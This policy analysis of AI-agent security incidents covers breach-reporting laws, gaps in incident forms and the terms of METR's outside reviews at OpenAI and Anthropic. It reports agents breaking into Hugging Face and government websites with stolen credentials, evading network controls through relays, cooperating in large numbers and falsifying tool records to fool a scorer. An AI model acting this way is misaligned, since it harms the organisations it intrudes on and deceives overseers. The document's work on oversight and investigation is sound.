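Confidentiality is the hardest of these problems when the developer doesn't yet know whom to tell. Two months after its first disclosure, OpenAI was still working out the full extent of its agents' activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026). It was reviewing old runs month by month, backwards from July, and had published anonymised summaries of what it found. Anonymity protects the victims OpenAI has notified, but an organisation it hasn't yet reached can't recognise itself in a summary that mentions only "use of exposed credentials".

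Outsiders have filled some of these gaps. Transluce, an AI research lab, found signs that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on a US Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department's review found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state websites, some of which it couldn't clearly attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI might be able to settle those cases by checking its logs.

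A developer can publish the network addresses its agents used, with dates, to help affected organisations it hasn't identified. Any administrator could then search old server logs for those addresses without waiting for a notice. The search would miss traffic that agents sent through relays, as they did in July, so the list should also include the relays investigators know about and the periods when agents used them.

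## What do reporting laws and standards require, and what do they leave out?

Companies sent most of the notices in these cases voluntarily. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report such an incident. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, but it does not require anyone to report an intrusion.

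Two groups of laws partly cover break-ins by AI agents. Older laws require the organisation that was harmed to report when someone gets access to personal data or disrupts a service, while newer ones require the developer to report when an AI model does something dangerous. An agent's break-in can go unreported under both, because the affected organisation may not know about it and the developer may not meet the threshold. A company that only runs somebody else's model, like the haulage company, usually won't have to report under either.

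### Harm to data or services

Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to report personal data breaches to its data protection authority. The controller must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must describe the breach, with rough numbers of people and records where possible, and give a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures taken or planned. The controller can send this information in phases.

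When the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people concerned, in plain language and without undue delay. Failing to notify can cost up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. Even when no notice is due, the controller must document the facts, effects and remedy, so an unreported breach should still leave a record similar to a short postmortem.

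The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would relax these rules by extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk is high. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) reported that the proposal was still in committee on 20 August 2026 and that the 72-hour rule remained in force. The new threshold would matter more than the extra day, because a company could more easily decide that it didn't have to tell the authority that an agent had read its files if there was no sign that anyone meant to misuse them.

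The GDPR also has a gap that the Omnibus wouldn't close. A processor, meaning a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach. A developer whose agent has broken in has no matching duty, because it isn't handling the data on the victim's behalf. The 72 hours start only when the controller becomes aware of the breach, so for the two organisations Anthropic first reached in July, they didn't start until its message arrived.

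NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to themselves, or considerable damage to others. The reports come in stages:

- within 24 hours, an early warning that includes whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act
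- within 72 hours, a first assessment of severity and impact, with indicators of compromise if available
- within a month of that second report, a final account with the likely root cause or type of threat

The final account is the closest thing to a postmortem in this group of laws. Suspected malice can also determine whether a company must report an incident at all. A 2024 Commission regulation sets detailed thresholds for cloud providers and similar companies, and several depend on access or data loss that is "suspectedly malicious". A victim will nearly always suspect malice on the first day, as Hugging Face did, so companies would probably report most agent intrusions. It is less clear what a company should do if it learns on the second day that the intruder was an AI agent running someone's benchmark.

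Every US state has a breach notification law. Most apply when somebody acquires certain kinds of personal information, typically a name with a social security, driving licence or bank account number. California also counts a username or email address with a password. Since January 2026, California has given organisations 30 days from discovery to notify residents. The notice must use set headings, which include what happened, what information was involved, and what the reader can do. If more than 500 residents are affected, the organisation must also send a copy to the state attorney general.

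Listed companies must also follow a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. A company must disclose the nature, scope and timing of a cybersecurity incident, and its likely effect on the business, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. The four days start when the company makes that decision, which can be some time after it learns of the intrusion.

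The broadest federal reporting duty, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), isn't in force yet. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains that it will cover organisations in 16 sectors. They will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily.

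### Dangerous behaviour by a model

These duties are new. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

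The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to send a first report about disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Each period starts when the signatory knows, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

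Under the Code, a report should cover far more than any breach law requires. It should identify the model, the chain of events, and the victims, and analyse the root cause, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed. The Commission has published a matching template, which states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

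Article 73 of the same Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or within ten for a death and two for the most severe or widespread cases. The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate at once (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It also must not alter evidence in ways that could compromise a later evaluation, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. Article 55 has no such protection for evidence. A separate AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the start of most of the high-risk rules.

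California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers of frontier models, the largest ones, 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury
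- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill summarizes catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the statute also counts serious injuries. The report can be very short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

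New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. New York's legislature first passed a broader version, which listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would have had a good chance of qualifying under that version, but the governor and legislature replaced the wording before it could take effect.

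### Which duties applied to the Hugging Face incident?

The verdicts below use the facts that Hugging Face and OpenAI have published, so a regulator with the full records might reach different ones.

| Duty | Who would owe it | Did it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, record of the breach | Hugging Face | Almost certainly | Agents logged in with users' credentials and copied files from a private account |
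| GDPR, notice to an authority | Hugging Face | Probably | Few controllers could show that stolen credentials posed no likely risk |
| GDPR, notice to individuals | Hugging Face | Arguable | It depends on whether the risk to them was high |
| NIS2 | Hugging Face | Arguable | It depends on whether the company counts as a cloud provider, and on the impact |
| State breach laws | Hugging Face | Arguable | Access tokens don't clearly match the listed kinds of information |
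| SEC rule | Neither | No | Both were private companies in July |
| CIRCIA | Neither | No | The final rule isn't in force |
| AI Act, Article 55 | OpenAI | Arguable | The harm may be too slight, and the main model was never on the market |
| AI Act, Article 73 | OpenAI | No | A hacking test is not a high-risk use |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | No, according to the state | No injury or catastrophe; the deception clause is arguable |
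| RAISE and SB 315 | OpenAI | No | They start in 2027 |

Hugging Face's duty to record its own breach was the only one that almost certainly applied. The Record reported that on 16 July the company was still assessing whether partner or customer data was affected. Phased GDPR notices are meant for this situation.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 required the incident to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a legal analysis they link to, concludes in its summary that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. The Commission has indicated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance isn't binding.

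The fundamental-rights clause may be the best basis for a duty to report under the definition itself. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, and an agent that reads people's private files without permission might cause an infringement of the rules protecting it. That argument would work for an intrusion that reached many people's data, but it is weaker here because the agents took mostly benchmark material and credentials.

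A second, less discussed problem is that the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Compliance Hub argues that a literal reading leaves a gap for models still in development. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran the unreleased research prototype. A regulator could build a case on the few that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, but their actions were a small part of the intrusion. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents in a sandbox. A developer could therefore have a clearer duty to report a minor incident with a product than a serious one with a more dangerous prototype.

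OpenAI informed the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, treats this as a formal filing under the Act, while the coverage summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) calls the documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntary disclosures. The AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers in August, found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. In a separate case, the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had been in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to file one. Until the Commission or a court settles the threshold for reporting, each developer will decide for itself whether an incident meets it.

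In California, the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Mission Local, which reported the hearing, describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. But the statute's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym wasn't designed to test whether a model would deceive its developer, so the exception probably didn't excuse OpenAI from reporting.

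The rest of the clause is harder to satisfy. Agents falsified tool records to fool a scorer, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, but that scorer did not exist. They got past the network controls by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. The state would also have to find that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Some people would say that 700 agents cooperating in a break-in showed such a risk. The office hasn't published its reasoning, so it's unclear whether it considered this clause or stopped at the lack of injuries.

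A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Limiting a disaster agency's workload is sensible, but the law could have excluded ordinary office break-ins and still covered an attack by the company's own models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leadership opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack.

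A shorter deadline would have made no difference to the first disclosure. OpenAI's investigators made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July and published the next day. Counted from 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 25 July, and SB 53's 15-day deadline on 4 August. In the Australian case, OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell the first agency, longer than any of these deadlines. The notice went to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. These deadlines are for reports to a government office, and neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into.

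### Information the forms don't ask for

Three voluntary schemes collect reports of incidents that no law covers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in 2025. Its 29 criteria, which countries and databases can share, cover the harm, who suffered it, the AI system, its developer, and the organisation using it.

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue built mostly from press reports. Its entry for the Hugging Face case, number 1604, is dated 11 July and based on 12 reports. The entry's list of implicated AI systems includes both models, but also ExploitGym, which is the test, and Hugging Face's production infrastructure, which is the victim. The entry also still describes the prototype as an "unidentified pre-release" model, although OpenAI corrected that description in July.

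The research organisation MITRE runs AI Incident Sharing, a scheme in which contributors exchange anonymised reports. It grew out of MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so it mainly suits reports of attacks on those systems. To describe how agents got into Hugging Face, an analyst could use ATT&CK, MITRE's separate catalogue of hacking techniques, which CISA's revised form now uses. But ATT&CK is for describing what an intruder did, and is little help in explaining why a model did it.

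The table shows whether the main forms and rules request each of six facts that a postmortem on an agent needs. "Free text" means a reporter could mention the fact in a general description but isn't prompted to.

| Form or rule | Actor | Aim | Checkpoint | Scaffold | Prompts | Other party's reference number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR notice | Nature of the breach only | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text | No; the draft EU form has only the reporter's own |
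| NIS2 reports | Whether the act seems unlawful or malicious | Only as malice | Free text | Free text | Free text | No |
| State breach notices; SEC filing | Free text | Free text | No | No | No | No |
| CISA's form; CIRCIA | Insider or hacker; CIRCIA adds the identity of those responsible, if known | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text | No |
| Code of Practice | The model | Only through the root cause | Model, with no separate line for the checkpoint | Only as a contributing factor | Yes, as inputs | No |
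| SB 53 | Whether the model was in internal use | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text | No |
| OECD framework | Developer and user of the system | The system's task | System version | No | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Developer, user and systems | Free text | No | No | No | Its own public number |

The Code of Practice comes closest, because a developer that properly completed the Code's root-cause analysis would cover most of the first five columns. But the Code applies only to signatories, and only after they have decided that an incident is serious.

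No form in the table links the developer's account to the affected organisation's. Hugging Face's police report, any notice it sent to a data protection authority, and OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office all concern the same intrusion, but an official with one of them would have no reference number for finding the others. Matching them is harder still when the developer leaves the victim's name out of its public account, as Anthropic and Meta did, because a press search won't connect the two either.

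### The smallest additions that would help

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to attribute an agent to its developer. These are good aims, but "near miss" could mean almost anything in a company that runs millions of tests. A narrower trigger would cover the cases in this report's period better:

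> A model, in any setting, used a credential or got past a security control to gain access to another organisation's or person's computer system or account without the owner's permission.

This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, all four of Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare break-in, without requiring anyone to prove injury or guess at the model's aim. It would leave out the German wiki, which anyone could edit. The number of reports should be manageable. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, and OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by late September, some of them about less serious activity. The definition would also cover prototypes, though the EU would also have to amend its exclusion for pre-market testing.

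The second addition is a duty to tell the affected organisation, modelled on the GDPR rule for processors. The developer, or the operator if it finds out first, would have to notify the organisation within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting an intrusion. This would help victims more than a faster report to a regulator, since only the organisation can replace its passwords. The notice would also start the organisation's own reporting period under the GDPR. A small operator would have to send only this notice. Developers might send many vague warnings to protect themselves, so the notice should have to include the time of access, the account or machine involved, and a named contact.

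Third, the victim's and developer's forms need different new boxes. The victim won't have seen the checkpoint or system prompt, so its form needs only two: whether an AI agent took part (yes, suspected, no or unknown, with the developer and operator if known), and the reference number of any related report. The developer's form should add the checkpoint, the scaffold and its version, the prompts, and a sentence on the agent's apparent aim with the evidence for it. Each box should allow "unknown" and "held for investigators", because a blank could mean either.

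Adding the reference number is probably the easiest of these changes. The draft GDPR form from the EDPB (2026), the board of EU data protection authorities, already has boxes for the controller's internal reference and for the number of its own earlier notice. A third box would link the notice to somebody else's. According to Conventus Law, the Omnibus would also create a single entry point for GDPR, NIS2 and other reports. That system could issue one number for everybody involved in an incident. More boxes could make the form more disjointed, though. Peter Craddock, in *Comments on the EDPB Template*, complains that the draft already separates questions that belong together, such as the nature of an incident and its consequences, so the two new boxes should sit next to the question about the nature of the incident.

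Article 73's rule against altering evidence should extend to general-purpose models. Responders could still cut off an agent and rebuild machines, but they would first have to copy what they were about to erase, unless waiting would let the intrusion spread.

For the supplier in the haulage example, all this would add two lines to an ordinary GDPR notice:

> AI agent involved: yes. Operated by the haulage company; developer's name requested.
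> Related report: the haulage company's notice of Thursday, reference HC-07.

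## Who should investigate, and on what terms?

Reporting rules mostly leave the developer to investigate itself. It has the transcripts, the weights and the staff who were on duty, so nobody else could do the work as quickly. But it could lose customers or lawsuits because of what it finds, and it chooses which questions to ask. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let three outsiders check part of its account of the Hugging Face incident. People have argued since about whether the terms let them check it properly.

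### METR's framework

METR supplied two of the three. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, it had described what such an investigation should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Developers would log every incident in which an agent acted against its users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in a report that May, so someone would have to choose which to investigate in depth.

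Some of METR's questions are about what the agents did. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. The remaining questions, about root causes, are whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

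Transcripts alone can't answer most questions about causes, so METR asks that investigators also run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would have complete transcripts or the original test environments, interview staff, and use a prompted model to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include ablations, in which someone retrains a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour changes.

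METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests that a narrower one could come first, to give the public the basic facts.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed terms on 29 July, one day after METR published its framework, and the reviewers started work on site that evening. The agreement listed seven questions. According to Wijk and colleagues, six closely matched questions in the framework: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. That question was useful, but it was also the most likely to shift some responsibility onto the benchmark's creators.

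The agreement left out:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security compromise went
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
- the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July
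- whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face

All seven agreed questions concern the agents or their test, so outsiders examined the models' behaviour and only OpenAI examined its own decisions. For example, after an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised letting the run continue. The alert fell within the agreed dates, but none of the questions covered it.

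OpenAI also set the dates. It chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The reviewers could not check the reason for the start date, since that was out of scope too. Nearly all the transcripts they received dated from 7 July or later.

The reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not resample the research prototype, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

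The reviewers also had limited time and computing power. The original plan was for two days on site, and OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI first capped their use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for them, at 40 million tokens a minute, and eventually raised the cap to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one search through all of them would have taken more than two and a half hours under the first cap and about 16 minutes under the last, and an investigation needs many searches. A developer could seriously weaken an investigation through a technical setting like this without refusing any request.

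METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted free credits for the computing. Credits that investigators can spend only on the investigation are more like access than income, so they are probably the least worrying of the terms.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a high-level description of the scope and terms. In return, the reviewers could open with a statement about the redactions, in which they told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text marked. This arrangement is worth copying, because without it readers can't distinguish a gap in the evidence from a deletion. But the reviewers also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Those changes go beyond factual correction, and a redaction statement doesn't cover them.

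### Was it independent?

On 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the reviewers anything they requested, and whether it had given them data about the German wiki, which outside researchers made public nine days after the reviewers' report. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is right, the agreement excluded one of the most important questions, which was whether there was a broader pattern.

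Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI object to the whole arrangement. In a *Guardian* article quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they write that, as far as they know, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody threatens them.

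Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and wants to reduce the disincentives to sharing information about incidents. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from giving outsiders access. They admit that these concerns influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for bringing them into a live investigation and for answering questions and collecting data during a busy period, and they consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

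This is a reasonable position for an organisation with no legal powers. If a developer lets no investigators in, there are no access terms to criticise. But taking this position also means conceding the critics' main point that voluntary access affects what investigators write.

The report itself suggests that the effect was limited. It publicly disagrees with OpenAI about the agents' main motive and discloses falsified tool records in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The reviewers also tested their own coverage and reported the poor result, which got them a much better dataset. Reviewers who were mainly protecting OpenAI would probably have done none of this.

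The narrow scope was the more serious problem. Most of what is known about OpenAI's missed warnings, the training that rewarded break-ins and the later takeover of its research cluster comes from OpenAI's own account. METR's framework allows for a quick, narrow first investigation, but the excluded questions still need a second one. Until that happens, a postmortem should call the work at OpenAI an independent study of the agents' behaviour, not an independent investigation of the incident.

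### The agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR better terms in an agreement, announced on 9 September, for an independent investigation of all four of Anthropic's incidents. METR would see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, which the two sides could extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

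| Term | METR's framework | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |
| Questions | Behaviour, root causes and planned fixes | Seven, with causes in training and fixes excluded | Four incidents; no list of questions announced |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, selected by OpenAI | Include some from outside the period of the incidents |
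| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | May share confidential information |
| Running the models | All those involved | GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype | Not announced |
| Training data | Searchable | No | Not announced |

Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while assembling files for METR, so the agreement helped before the investigation had properly begun. A company has a strong reason to check its own records first if it knows an outsider will look through them.

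METR does not appear to have published any results by 5 December, more than twelve weeks after the announcement. The two sides may simply have extended the term.

METR published two other pieces of work on Anthropic that autumn that could be mistaken for the incident investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information but had to let METR disclose that it had done so. It allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid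 helping competitors.

An investigator with deeper access sees more secrets, which helps explain why the better terms led to many redactions while the terms with the broadest power to suppress led to none. An incident investigation may lose less to redaction, because a record of a company's model attacking a stranger's server is less commercially sensitive than the speed of the company's research. But negotiators should settle before work begins which kinds of evidence the company can't remove, such as records of the model's actions on other people's systems.

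Cotra (2026), one of the three reviewers at OpenAI, has since argued in a personal capacity that published evidence matters more than an auditor's verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. An AI evaluator therefore has no accepted standards to apply, unlike an accountant checking a company's books. Outsiders can't develop such standards if they have to rely on an evaluator's private judgement.

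### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in frontier models and independence, which rules out holding equity in Anthropic.

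Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not really independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

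The most serious of these objections is that a company can revoke the investigators' access. The social ties are hard to avoid while so few people can interpret a transcript of several million tokens, and most of those who can have worked with the developers' staff. Disclosing the ties and keeping close friends off a case would help, but disclosure doesn't help investigators once a company has withdrawn their access.

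If METR's team is embedded at Anthropic and a model then breaks into another organisation, METR may have to investigate whether its own team missed the signs. An investigator from a different organisation should take such a case. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a precedent. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s because it might need to criticise the department's own regulators.

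### Investigators who don't need permission

The NTSB investigates civil air crashes in the United States whether or not the airline agrees. It can demand documents and testimony, and operators must preserve wreckage and records. It usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and a full report a year or two later. This schedule resembles METR's idea of a quick first investigation followed by a longer one.

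The airline and the manufacturer still take part, because they know the aircraft best. They supply technical staff, who work under the NTSB's direction, and they can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the report. In 2024 Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown out of one of its aircraft in flight. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company controlled the investigators' access.

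Investigators can have compulsory access to evidence without publishing all of it. The NTSB can't release cockpit recordings, but it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. A law on AI incidents could protect training methods in a similar way, so that investigators wouldn't have to negotiate over thirty passages of raw reasoning. US law also keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for staff to be candid, which is also much of the reason engineers write blameless postmortems.

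The Cyber Safety Review Board is a closer precedent because it dealt with cyber incidents, but it had weaker powers. The US government set it up in 2022 to review major incidents, with members from government and industry, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Its best-known report covered a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. That September, Microsoft published a blog post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

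A company's published postmortem was therefore wrong for six months, until outside questioning got it corrected. A board without legal powers can achieve this when a company cooperates. But the board never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, which had prompted its creation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. To be safer from such a dismissal, a body that investigates AI incidents would need to be established by statute, with fixed terms for its members.

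### Proposals for a public investigator

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB, according to Common Dreams. It could compel documents and testimony and would have staff able to examine the systems involved. Under their proposal, it would open investigations only on clear triggers and keep them to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several technical investigations at once. The body could also bring in outside experts such as METR, whose researchers would then have access that a developer couldn't withdraw and less reason to worry that a blunt report would keep them from being invited back.

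Most of the bills under discussion provide for audits or oversight of AI models rather than investigations of incidents. Reuters (2026) reported on 23 July that six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. A separate AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model. Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would, by his account, require independent auditing and oversight. California's legislature has advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

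Audits might prevent some incidents, but they don't replace an investigation. An auditor checks a company's practices against a standard, while an investigator starts from an event and may find that the standard was wrong. OpenAI's network rules might have passed an audit in April, because a package store looked like a harmless exception.

Congress has begun its own inquiries. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, calls for an evaluation of systemic failures, leading to regulation. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to appear, Liu (2026) reports in *Senate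 Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified about the agents, which his organisation had studied under OpenAI's terms.

Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but they have few people who could resample a model or check a falsified tool record. Their inquiries also tend to end when political interest fades. Courts can compel evidence too. Liu reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, seeking an order barring its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If it goes ahead, the two sides may have to exchange documents, but each will look for evidence that helps it win, and a settlement could keep the rest of the evidence private.

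A public investigator with the NTSB's powers looks like the best of these options for serious intrusions, though it would be expensive and would have to compete with the developers for staff. It would also need to learn of incidents, and Senator Andy Kim warned at the hearing that many may never become public. If developers had to report every unauthorised entry into somebody else's system, the investigator could choose a few cases a year from those reports.

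Until such a body exists, investigators can negotiate for more than METR and Redwood got in July. They should be able to extend the dates and add questions when the evidence leads outside the agreed scope. They should also be able to ask staff about decisions as well as models. A developer that has locked a model away could let investigators run it in a sealed environment under supervision. The developer should see the draft to correct facts and identify secrets, but leave the emphasis and tone to the investigators.

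Smaller incidents need much less. The haulage company's transcript has 212 tool calls, and an engineer chosen by the supplier could read it in a day. The company would only have to agree in advance that the engineer may tell the supplier everything the transcript shows about its server.
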